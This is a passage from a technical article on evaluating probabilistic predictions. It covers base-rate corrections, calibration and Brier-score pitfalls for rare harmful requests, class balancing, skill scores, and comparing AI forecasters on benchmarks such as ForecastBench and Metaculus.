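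A stated probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds are 1 on the balanced test and 1/999 in use, so the corrected odds are 9/999. This gives a probability of about 0.009, which matches the table. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe this problem for case-control studies, where researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include.

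The correction subtracts the same amount, here 6.9, from the log-odds of every prediction, so the order of the items and the AUROC do not change. Any existing error in the log-odds also stays the same, which can matter a great deal near the top of the scale. If a classifier outputs 0.999 on the balanced test where the true frequency is 0.99, the gap is only 0.009. After the correction, it outputs 0.50 where the true frequency is 0.09. A classifier can therefore have an excellent ECE on a balanced test and still give very misleading alarms in use.

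### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, which is known as label shift or prior probability shift. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is reasonable when the outcome causes the features. For example, a flu epidemic changes how many people have flu, but people with flu still cough about as often as before.

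It is less reasonable when the features cause the outcome. Suppose the yearly risk of a heart attack is 5% for younger patients and 20% for older ones, and a model predicts exactly these risks. If a clinic's share of older patients rises from 50% to 90%, the base rate rises from 12.5% to 18.5%. The model's predictions are still correct for both groups, but the correction would raise them from 20% to 28% for older patients and from 5% to 8% for younger ones. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes but the probability of the outcome given those features doesn't.

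The assumption also fails if the kinds of harmful or harmless items in the test differ from those the classifier receives in use. Test designers often include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as questions about poisons from worried parents. If the classifier assigns 0.9 to 10% of these but only 1% of ordinary harmless requests, the true frequency of harmful requests among those scored 0.9 in use is 900/10,890, or 0.083. The correction would give 0.009, which understates the risk by a factor of nine. The assumption usually fails for a language model's confidence in its own answers too, as with the reweighted scores described earlier.

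The evaluator also needs the new base rate and can estimate it without labels from the share of requests that get a high score. In the running example, this share is 0.10 + 0.80π′, so the evaluator can solve for π′. But if harmless requests score 0.9 slightly more often in use than in the test (10.1% of the time instead of 10%), the estimate is 0.00225 instead of 0.001. For rare events, labeling a random sample is safer, although 10,000 requests would contain only about ten harmful ones. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that classifiers are often overconfident, so their probabilities need calibrating on the original data before they are used for this kind of estimate.

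### Why the ECE looks small for rare events

At a base rate of 0.1%, a system that always states 0 has an ECE of 0.001, although it never detects anything. One that always states 1% overstates the risk tenfold and has an ECE of 0.009, which most readers would consider excellent. The scores for four constant forecasts are as follows, assuming enough items that chance doesn't matter:

| Stated on every item | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
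|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.001000 | infinite |
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.001000 | 0.0093 |
| 0.001 (the truth) | 0 | 0.000999 | 0.0079 |
| 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.001080 | 0.0146 |

Overstating a risk also raises the ECE more than understating it by the same factor, yet understating is often the more dangerous mistake in harm detection. Stating ten times the true risk adds 0.009 to the ECE, while stating a tenth of it adds 0.0009.

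A more realistic classifier states different probabilities for different requests, but nearly all of them are close to zero. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and an evaluator uses three bins:

| Stated probability | Requests | Harmful | Mean stated | Observed | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 99,700 | 40 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 200 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
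| 0.5 to 1 | 100 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0004 |

The ECE is 0.0009, slightly better than if the classifier always output 0. But when the classifier outputs more than 0.1, it overstates the risk by a factor of two or more on average. Someone would act on these requests, yet they make up only 0.3% of the total weight. Ten equal-mass bins would not fix this, because the 300 requests would share a bin with 9,700 others and add only about 0.007 to that bin's gap.

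A smaller test would also have very few harmful items in the upper bins. With 10,000 requests in the same proportions, the top bin would hold ten requests, four of them harmful. A 95% interval for the true frequency would run from 12% to 74%, which barely excludes the stated 80%.

In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared 21 classifiers on real tabular data and found a related weakness. The classifier that always predicts the base rate came first on a measure similar to the ECE, with an average rank of 3.16, but only three of the others tended to do worse on log loss.

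### The Brier score and rare events

The Brier score has a similar problem, because its uncertainty term is only about 0.001 at a base rate of 0.1%. In the table of constant forecasts, overstating the risk tenfold raises the Brier score by only 8% but log loss by 85%.

Rounding can hide the small difference in Brier score between a useful model and a constant forecast of 0. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) note in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* that always forecasting 0 gets a Brier score of 0.02 in simulations with a 2% event rate. Their ordinary models also had a median score of 0.02, although they were much better than chance at separating the two classes.

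*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that low Brier scores can be misleading. In one simulation, about 7% of people had osteoporosis, and a model that overstated their risk by 10 percentage points had a median Brier score of 0.064. A model that stated everyone's true probability of being a smoker scored 0.168, because smoking was more common and harder to predict. In another simulation, with true risks from 0 to 20% and 300 people per test, stating everyone's true risk scored worse than stating the observed base rate about 6% of the time.

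#### A dispute about forecasts of zero

Jewson argued in *The problem with the Brier score* (2004) that meteorologists should stop using the score. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each time, and one forecaster always states 0% while another always states 25%. Jewson considers the 0% forecast a disaster, because it rules out something that happens fairly often, while 25% is only somewhat too high. But the 0% forecast gets the better (lower) expected Brier score, 0.1000 compared with 0.1125. The same happens with a true probability of 1/1,000 and forecasts of 0 and 1/400.

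Because the score is proper, a forecaster who states the true 10% beats both, with an expected score of 0.09. Hoessly shows that an error adds its square to the expected score, whatever the base rate. The forecast of 0 is off by 0.10 and adds 0.01, while the forecast of 25% is off by 0.15 and adds 0.0225. A proper score gives the true probability the best expected score, but it doesn't always rank two wrong forecasts in the order people would assume.

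Hoessly accepts that the order may differ from human judgement, and the difference matters for some users. The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold at which someone might act. Someone who acts when the risk is above 1% would wrongly do nothing after a forecast of 0, but would act correctly after a forecast of 25%. With a threshold of 20%, the forecast of 0 would lead to the right decision and the forecast of 25% to the wrong one. People who guard against rare disasters usually have low thresholds, so Jewson's preference makes sense for them, and log loss reflects it better.

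Jewson's alternative, the likelihood, ranks forecasts in the same way as log loss. It gives a forecast of 0 the worst possible score only if the event occurs during the test, not always, as Jewson claims. If the true probability is 1/1,000 and the test has 500 items, there is a 61% chance that the event never occurs, and a forecast of 0 then gets a perfect score under both measures.

### Measuring errors by class

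Since harmless items dominate the average, one remedy is to measure calibration separately for each class. Some of the methods used for this don't actually measure calibration.

With two classes, averaging the ECE for the probability of "harmful" and the ECE for the probability of "harmless" gives the same score as either one alone. If a system states 0.8 for "harmful" and the true frequency is 0.4, it also states 0.2 for "harmless", where the true frequency is 0.6, so the gap is 0.4 both times. Per-class errors are more useful with many classes, but most stated probabilities for a rare class are still close to zero.

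Another way is to look only at the items that turned out to be harmful. This selects on the outcome, and even a perfectly calibrated system then has a gap. Suppose a system states 0.5 on 100 requests, of which 50 are harmful, and 0.01 on 5,000 others, of which 50 are harmful. Among the 100 harmful requests, the average stated probability is 0.255 and the observed frequency is 1, so the gap is 0.745. For any calibrated system with stated probabilities f, the gap is

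1 − E[f²] / E[f]

This is because a request with stated probability f has a chance f of being harmful, so it counts with weight f in the average over harmful requests. The gap is zero only if the system always states 0 or 1 and is always right, so the gap measures discrimination.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, criticize an earlier study for a similar mistake. It claimed that balancing the training data improved probability estimates, because the Brier score on the rarer class fell. But that only shows that the stated probabilities on that class moved closer to 1. A system that states 1 for everyone would get a perfect score on this measure.

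#### A clinical study with very large class errors

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 medical conditions in intensive care patients. They report that a low overall ECE hides severe miscalibration for patients who have a condition. For a model using health records, the overall ECE was 1.4%, but the average error was 60% for patients with the condition and 14% for those without it.

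The paper's formula for the class error groups patients by predicted class, which would be a fair test of calibration because the prediction is known before the outcome. But the paper's estimator keeps only patients whose true label is that class, so it selects on the outcome.

Gastrointestinal bleeding shows the effect. It had a base rate of 7.08% in the training data. Consider a model that states 7.08% for every patient, which amounts to answering "no" with 92.92% confidence. If the base rate is the same in the test data, this model is perfectly calibrated. But it is wrong about every patient who has the condition and right about every patient who doesn't:

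| | Overall error | Patients with bleeding | Patients without bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-record model, as reported | 0.58% | 91.64% | 6.89% |
| Stating the base rate for everyone | 0% | 92.92% | 7.08% |

The reported numbers are almost what a calibrated model with no information would get. The model's AUROC was 0.628, so it had little ability to tell which patients had bleeding. The figures are consistent with a model that rarely makes positive predictions, although Lechuga López and colleagues interpret the large error as overconfidence in those predictions.

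Their practical warning still matters. They studied selective prediction, in which a model passes its uncertain cases to a doctor. If the model gives a patient with bleeding an 8% risk, it will look confident and may not pass the case on. Recalibration can't fix this, because the 8% may be correct given the information the model has. The solution is to give the model better information or lower the hospital's threshold for review.

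#### What to measure instead

An evaluator can select items by their stated probability. In the example with 100,000 requests, the 300 requests above 0.1 have an average stated probability of 0.43, and 20% of them are harmful. Their ECE is 0.23, compared with 0.0009 for the whole test. The evaluator should choose the cut-off in advance, ideally the level at which someone would act.

Logarithmic axes make miscalibration at low probabilities easier to see on a reliability diagram. On ordinary axes, a point with a stated probability of 1% and an observed frequency of 0.1% is almost on the diagonal. On logarithmic axes, it is as far from the diagonal as a point with a stated probability of 100% and a frequency of 10%. The bins can follow the same scale, for example from 0.01% to 0.1% and from 0.1% to 1%.

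Such a plot needs error bars, because the precision of each point depends on the number of harmful items in its bin. For a rare event, the relative standard error of the estimated frequency is about 1/√k, where k is the number of harmful items. With four harmful items, it is 50%. Reducing it to 10% takes 100 harmful items, or about 100,000 requests at a frequency of 0.1%. A frequency of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, but the evaluator can show an upper limit for a bin with no harmful items. If none of 3,000 requests is harmful, the 95% upper limit is about 0.1%.

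### Balancing the training data

Developers often balance the training data because a classifier trained on rare events may label everything as negative. They can discard items from the larger class (undersampling), duplicate items from the smaller class (oversampling), or create artificial items between existing ones, most often with SMOTE. All three raise the base rate of the rare event in the training data, so the model will probably overestimate how likely the event is in use.

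van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this with logistic regression in simulations. They measured the calibration intercept, the constant that has to be added to a model's log-odds to make its average prediction correct. A negative value means the model overstates the risk. If a model learns from balanced data, the base-rate formula predicts an intercept of ln(π/(1 − π)), which is −4.6 at an event rate of 1%, −2.2 at 10% and −0.8 at 30%. The median intercepts in the simulations were −4.5 or lower, −2.1 or lower and −0.7 or lower. Balancing didn't improve the AUROC.

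Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The table sets some of their intercepts beside the values that the formula predicts for models trained on balanced data:

| Outcome and model | Event rate | Predicted | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
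| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The formula works well for undersampling, which keeps real patients from both classes. It can fail for oversampling and SMOTE, probably because a flexible model can memorize duplicated patients or learn to recognize artificial ones. Applying the full correction to the last two models in the bottom row would make their risk estimates far too low.

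Across all datasets, balancing raised the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080 and didn't improve discrimination overall. The comparison is less reliable for cardiovascular death, because the developers may already have weighted the classes equally in the model trained on the original data. That model had an intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201, whereas always predicting a probability of 0 would score about 0.03. The overall conclusion still holds, since most of the other models show the same pattern.

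#### Whether recalibration repairs the damage

In the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, adjusting the model's intercept brought the calibration intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except where undersampling had left about 25 patients in each class, too few to properly fit a model with 24 predictors. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derive a correction for models trained on balanced data. In their simulations and on data from a stroke trial, the corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and had the same discrimination.

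Carriero and colleagues found that balancing did more lasting damage to calibration in other kinds of models. They combined six learning algorithms with four balancing methods, and also trained each algorithm on the original data. Adjusting the intercept fixed the average prediction, but many models still gave predictions that were too extreme or too cautious. However, support vector machines and random forests separated the classes slightly better after balancing, and some were also slightly better calibrated once the intercept was adjusted. Random forests with oversampling often stayed calibrated in the simulations, but not on real intensive care data.

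For most purposes, training on the original data and lowering the threshold for acting is simpler than balancing the data. In a study of ovarian tumours by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, an ordinary model with a threshold of 0.5 detected only 31% of cancers. Lowering the threshold to the base rate of 19% left the probabilities calibrated and gave about the same results as balancing the data, with 69% to 75% of cancers detected.

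### Balancing the test data

A better reason to balance a test set is that harmful requests are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample would need about 100,000 requests to include 100 harmful ones, so evaluators often collect harmful items separately. They can then weight each class to match its share in use. In a balanced test, each harmful item gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each harmless item gets 0.999/0.5, or 1.998. If the classifier was calibrated for balanced data, evaluators also have to correct its stated probabilities before computing calibration scores. Both steps rely on the items within each class resembling those in use.

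Equal numbers of harmful and harmless items are usually a poor choice, though, because the result can depend on a handful of harmless items. Suppose a test has 1,000 items of each class, and 500 harmful items and one harmless item score above 0.99. After weighting, the estimated frequency of harm above that score is 33%. But one harmless item in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate from 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the frequency could be from 8% to 95%. With 100,000 harmless items, 100 of which score above 0.99, the range is 29% to 38%. Once a test has several hundred harmful items, it is better to collect more harmless ones.

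## Comparing systems across different sets of questions

If two systems answer different questions, the one with the better score may just have had easier questions. Evaluators can compare each system with a reference forecast, adjust for the difficulty of each question, or score both systems only on the questions they share.

### Skill scores

A skill score measures how much better a system does than a reference forecast on the same items:

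skill = 1 − (system's score / reference forecast's score)

With the Brier score, a perfect system has a skill of 1, a system that matches the reference has a skill of 0, and a system that does worse than the reference has a negative skill. If the reference forecast is always the base rate of the test, its Brier score is the uncertainty term, so the skill is (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty.

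A skill score depends heavily on the reference forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed ForecastBench, a continuing test of how well AI systems forecast real events. The test also includes forecasts by superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments. On 57 questions taken from prediction markets, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083. Their skill is 0.67 when measured against always stating 50%, which would have scored 0.25, but 0.17 when measured against the market price, which scored 0.100.

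*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) criticizes skill scores for two other reasons. One is that a skill of 1 is usually unattainable, because it requires certainty about every outcome. In the earlier example with two groups, stating the true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gives a skill of only 0.16, although nobody with the same information could do better.

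Skill scores are also biased on small tests. Wheatcroft shows this for two systems that predict a quantity, such as a temperature, with equally large random errors. The expected skill of one relative to the other should be 0, but with N items it is 1 − N/(N − 2), or −0.25 for ten items. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two systems' scores because it is unbiased.

### Skill that comes from pooling

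Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather better than by using each island's long-run average. Suppose one island is warm on 90% of days and the other on 10%. A forecaster who knows only these averages gives warm weather a probability of 0.9 every day on the first island and 0.1 on the second.

| Items scored | Forecaster's Brier score | Base rate | Reference's Brier score | Skill |
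|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm island | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Cold island | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Both islands | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The forecaster has no skill on either island but a skill of 0.64 on both together, because the pooled reference gives both islands the same forecast. The AUROC also rises, from 0.5 on each island to 0.90 on both together. In simulations with 40,000 days per island, Hamill and Juras found that the apparent skill kept growing as they moved the islands' average temperatures apart.

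Pooling also makes good and mediocre forecasters look more alike. A forecaster who halved the Brier score on both islands would have a skill of 0.50 on each. Their pooled skill would be 0.82, just 0.18 higher than that of a forecaster who knows only the averages.

Question types can have the same effect as the islands. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tests an AI forecasting agent called BLF on ForecastBench. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and the other half, called dataset questions, ask about time series such as share prices. The paper compares BLF with a baseline that uses no language model and, for each dataset question, forecasts the rate at which that type of question resolves "yes". It reports results on the Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*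 defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Converting back gives Brier scores on dataset questions of about 0.139 for BLF and 0.174 for the baseline. BLF therefore has a skill of 0.44 relative to always forecasting 50%, but only 0.20 relative to the baseline.

#### Two corrected formulas

Hamill and Juras suggest dividing the items into groups with similar base rates. Let group k have n_k of the N items, let B_k be the system's Brier score there, and let R_k be the score from always stating that group's base rate. One correction averages the reference scores before dividing:

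skill = 1 − [ Σ_k (n_k/N) B_k ] / [ Σ_k (n_k/N) R_k ]

The other computes each group's skill separately and then averages:

skill = Σ_k (n_k/N) (1 − B_k/R_k)

Both give 0 for the two islands, but they can disagree when some groups are harder to predict than others. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 questions about rare events that happen 5% of the time and 50 questions that are like coin tosses. Forecaster A is perfect on the rare events and states the base rate on the coin tosses. Forecaster B states the base rate on the rare events but beats it on the coin tosses.

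| | Brier score, rare events | Brier score, coin tosses | Average Brier score | Skill, averaging references | Skill, averaging skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.0475 | 0.15 | 0.099 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

When two systems answer the same questions, averaging the reference scores before computing skill always ranks the systems in the same order as their average Brier scores, because both averages are divided by the same number. This method therefore still gives more weight to groups with high uncertainty, as Hamill and Juras point out. Averaging the skills weights groups only by their size, but a single group can then dominate the result. If the events in a group happen 0.1% of the time and a system always states 5%, its Brier score for that group is only 0.0034, but its skill is −2.4.

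Small groups are also a problem if the evaluator estimates their base rates from the test itself. In a group of ten items, the observed base rate scores 10% better on average than the true one, so a forecaster who states the true rate will appear to have negative skill.

The effect can be large on real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US rain forecasts with the equitable threat score, which measures how well yes/no forecasts identify rainy days after allowing for lucky hits. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all the forecasts, but about 0.28 when they divided the country into six groups by how often it rains and averaged the groups' scores. They advise trusting such a score only after checking that it gives zero skill to a forecaster who states only the local averages.

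#### Simpson's paradox

Hamill and Juras connect the problem to Simpson's paradox, in which pooled data show a different pattern from every group in the pool. The paradox can reverse a ranking if systems answer different questions. Suppose system A has a Brier score of 0.20 on hard questions and 0.05 on easy ones, while system B has 0.22 and 0.07, so A is better on both kinds. If 80% of A's questions are hard but 20% of B's are, A's average is 0.17 and B's is 0.10.

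### Winkler's score

The ordinary skill score is also not proper, because its denominator depends on the outcomes. On a single question with a reference forecast of 10%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% maximizes their expected skill score by stating about 0.5%. The incentive to misreport fades as the number of questions grows, because each outcome then has little effect on the denominator.

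In 1994 Winkler proposed a score that avoids this. For a stated probability f, a reference c and an outcome y, the Brier version is

W = [ (c − y)² − (f − y)² ] / T

where T is (1 − c)² if f is at least c, and c² if f is lower. T is the largest improvement on the reference that a forecast on that side of c could achieve, and it doesn't depend on the outcome. A perfect forecast gets 1 and the reference gets 0. With c = 0.1, a forecast of 0.3 gets 0.40 if the event happens and −0.10 if it doesn't.

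The denominator in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) uses f where it should use a perfect forecast. This is probably a mistake, because that version would reward a forecaster for stating a number barely above c.

In Winkler's results for official rain forecasts in 20 US cities, the correlation between a city's score and how often it rains there was 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.76 for the ordinary skill score and 0.44 for Winkler's score. Lai and colleagues then studied six cities from Las Vegas to Portland. When they regressed each score on rain frequency, the slope was 0.95 for the ordinary skill score and 0.12 for Winkler's.

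This is decent evidence that Winkler's score depends less on the local climate, but there were only six cities, and forecasts may really be better in rainy places. The score is also unstable where events are rare. With c = 0.1, a forecast of 0.02 scores −15 if it rains. Lai and colleagues' confidence intervals were considerably wider for cities where it rains on fewer than 10% of days.

### Forecasters who choose their questions

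On many forecasting platforms, people choose which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that answering a question can then worsen a forecaster's expected average score, even if the forecaster knows the true probability. If the forecaster's average Brier score is p(1 − p), with p at most 0.5, an honest answer to a question with true probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q). This is higher, and therefore worse, than the forecaster's average whenever q is between p and 1 − p.

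For example, an average of 0.09 corresponds to p = 0.1. If a forecaster with this average has answered nine questions and adds one with a true probability of 0.3, the expected score on the new question is 0.21, and the expected average rises to 0.102. Any forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 would raise the 0.09 average whatever the outcome, because the error would be more than 0.3.

Scoring forecasters relative to the crowd changes the incentive but doesn't remove it. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows the event won't happen, stating 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen say good forecasters typically beat it by 0.05 or more, so they would protect their average by skipping the question.

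Adding up the relative scores instead of averaging them removes the reason to skip such questions, but it rewards copying. Suppose two people give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. If the event happens, their scores average 0.40, while a third person who copies their mean of 0.4 scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.20 and the copier scores 0.16. The copier beats the average either way without knowing anything about the question.

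Rankings can also be hard to interpret when entrants answer different numbers of questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot came 37th of 551 entrants in the Summer 2025 Cup on the forecasting platform Metaculus. It also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than 75% of the questions, because everyone ahead of it was in that group. The bot therefore beat most entrants but did worse than most of those who had answered that many questions.

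ForecastBench limits selective answering by requiring systems to answer 95% of the questions and entering 0.5 for any that are missing.

The evaluator's choice of questions also affects how systems compare. For one part of their simulated test, Lee and colleagues drew equal numbers of questions from each band of true probability in the middle of the scale, although most of the available questions in that range were near its ends. This helps a forecaster who always states 0.5. That forecaster's Brier score was 0.075 above the best possible without weighting, and 0.096 above it when the questions were weighted to match those available. The average for 24 language models hardly changed, from 0.141 without the weights to 0.143 with them. On average, the models therefore scored worse than the constant forecast by 0.066 without the weights and by 0.047 with them.

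### Adjusting for difficulty

Psychologists use item response theory (IRT) to compare students who took different exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. *An IRT forecasting model* applies this method to forecasts, because a person's average Brier score depends on which events they chose to forecast.

Most adjustments are simpler and subtract some measure of difficulty from each score. For example, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of a crowd forecast, which is the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people. It also uses a normalized score that compares each forecaster with others on the same question.

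The usual way to normalize is to subtract the question's average score and divide by the standard deviation of its scores. This puts all questions on one scale, but it can magnify trivial differences. A lead of 0.02 on a question where the standard deviation is 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.40 on a question where it is 0.20.

ForecastBench uses the formula

adjusted score = Brier score − γ_j + γ̄

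where γ_j is the difficulty of question j and γ̄ is the average difficulty. For questions from prediction markets, γ_j is the Brier score of the market price. For dataset questions there is no price, so ForecastBench estimates difficulty from all the systems' scores, by fitting

score of system i on question j = a_i + γ_j + error

where a_i is the system's own effect, which is lower for better systems.

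Here is an invented example with four market questions and two systems that each answered three of them:

| Question | Market price | Outcome | Market's score | A's forecast and score | B's forecast and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | not answered | 0.20: 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10: 0.01 | 0.20: 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.60: 0.16 | 0.50: 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.50: 0.25 | not answered |
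| Average | | | 0.165 | 0.140 | 0.110 |
| Adjusted average | | | 0.165 | 0.088 | 0.175 |

B has the better raw average only because it skipped question 4 and answered the easy question 1. A beat the market on every question it answered, while B never did. After adjustment, A is clearly ahead.

Fitting the equation for dataset questions to these scores would also put A ahead, by 0.06, which is its average lead on questions 2 and 3. Questions 1 and 4 don't affect the comparison because each has only one answer, and its difficulty can take whatever value fits that answer.

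According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ability was known. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true ability, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

### Where the adjustment fails

The fitted equation can compare two systems only if shared questions connect them, directly or through other systems. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports 2025 results of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison depends entirely on models that came in between.

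Errors add up along such a chain. If the superforecasters' lead over an intermediate model has a standard error of 0.01, and so does that model's lead over GPT-4.5, then the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 has a standard error of about 0.014. The intermediate model must also be equally good in both periods, which is doubtful if its knowledge is becoming outdated. For market questions, the price provides the link, so the market must be equally good in both periods.

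By August 2026, an AI system called Cassi had scored better than the superforecasters on market questions, but the comparison still used the superforecasters' forecasts from 2024. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment had objected in April that such comparisons rely on extrapolation. The company has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasting services, but its objection is sound.

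The adjustment also assumes that a harder question raises every system's expected score by the same amount. If the market price m is the true probability, a forecast of f has an expected score (f − m)² above the market's. Subtracting the market's score then removes the effect of the event's unpredictability and leaves only the system's squared distance from the price. That distance can still depend on the kind of question. A system that always states 0.5 has the same expected score as the market when the price is 0.5, but a score 0.16 worse when the price is 0.1 or 0.9. Its adjusted score therefore improves if more of its questions have prices near 0.5.

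Dominus found this pattern in 423,396 forecasts. The average forecaster did best relative to the market where the price was closest to 0.5. The difference between the most and least certain questions was 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' lead over the market (0.017). But among the strongest forecasters the difference was only 0.013, and correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their lead by less than 0.001. Additivity didn't hold here, but its failure didn't affect the conclusion.

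Adding back the average difficulty causes another problem, because this average changes as new questions resolve. ForecastBench now converts adjusted scores to the Brier Index. On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the average question had become about 37% harder, as measured by the market's own Brier score. Their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. Index values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same date.

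### Rates with a different denominator for each model

Some scores use a different set of questions for each model even when all the models take the same test. In November 2026, for example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported how often models guess on questions they could not answer correctly. Each model's rate is its wrong answers divided by the sum of its wrong answers and refusals, so the rate covers only the questions that model failed to answer correctly.

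Suppose a model improves between two versions by learning the answers to 200 questions that it used to decline, and nothing else changes. The table compares both versions with another model on the same 1,000 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as share of failures | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 400 | 240 | 360 | 40% | 24% | 38% |
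| New version | 600 | 240 | 160 | 60% | 24% | 29% |
| Other model | 200 | 320 | 480 | 40% | 32% | 62% |

The new version gives no more wrong answers than the old one, but its guessing rate rose from 40% to 60% because the 200 questions it learned are no longer counted in the denominator. The other model has the same guessing rate as the old version but gives a third more wrong answers.

The rate is useful for measuring how likely a model is to bluff when it doesn't know the answer. It doesn't show how many errors a user will see, and it compares models on questions of different difficulty, because a stronger model tends to fail on harder ones. Restricting the comparison to questions that both models failed would select on correctness, which causes the problems described for accuracy matching. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers lets readers calculate whichever rate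 they need.

### Comparing systems on the same questions

The simplest solution is to give both systems the same questions and average the differences between their scores. This needs no estimate of difficulty, and it is also more precise. The variance of the difference on a question is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is usually large, because a surprising outcome hurts both systems. Murphy found that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variance in performance. If two systems' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.62, a paired comparison needs only 38% as many questions per system as a comparison on separate sets.

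Murphy's results show how much the choice of questions can matter. BLF answered two sets of questions, one from October 2025 and one from November. Two rival systems had each answered only one of them. These are their overall scores on the Brier Index, where higher is better:

| Rival | Set answered | Rival's score | BLF on both sets | Apparent lead | BLF on the same set | Paired lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
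| Grok 4.20 | October | 70.5 | 73.3 | 2.8 | 71.9 | 1.4 |
| Foresight-32B | November | 69.3 | 73.3 | 4.0 | 74.9 | 5.6 |

Pairing halves BLF's lead over Grok, and the remaining lead isn't statistically significant. BLF's lead over Foresight grows because the November questions were easier for BLF.

Metaculus uses paired comparisons to test bots against professional forecasters. On a yes/no question, the score is based on the logarithm of the probability each side gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome a probability of 0.8 and the bots gave it 0.7, the professionals lead by 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about 13 points.

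*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so the result gives no evidence that either team was better, though it doesn't prove that they were equal. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 6 points in the bots' favour to 6.5 in the professionals'. A gap as large as the 20 points of spring 2025 is well outside that interval.

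The choice of team still affects the result. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. In the spring 2026 round, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions and faced the bots that finished in the top ten. If the leaderboard included those 99 questions, some bots made the team partly through luck on the questions used for the comparison, which biases the result in the bots' favour. Choosing the team from an earlier season's results would avoid this bias.

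## Reporting calibration in safety evaluations

A safety claim depends on calibration whenever someone acts on a stated probability. Users trust an answer because a model assigns it 95% confidence, operators block requests that a classifier rates above some threshold, and companies release models partly because they forecast a low rate of misbehaviour. Published reports of calibration scores often omit the information readers need to check such claims.

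### Where safety claims rely on calibration

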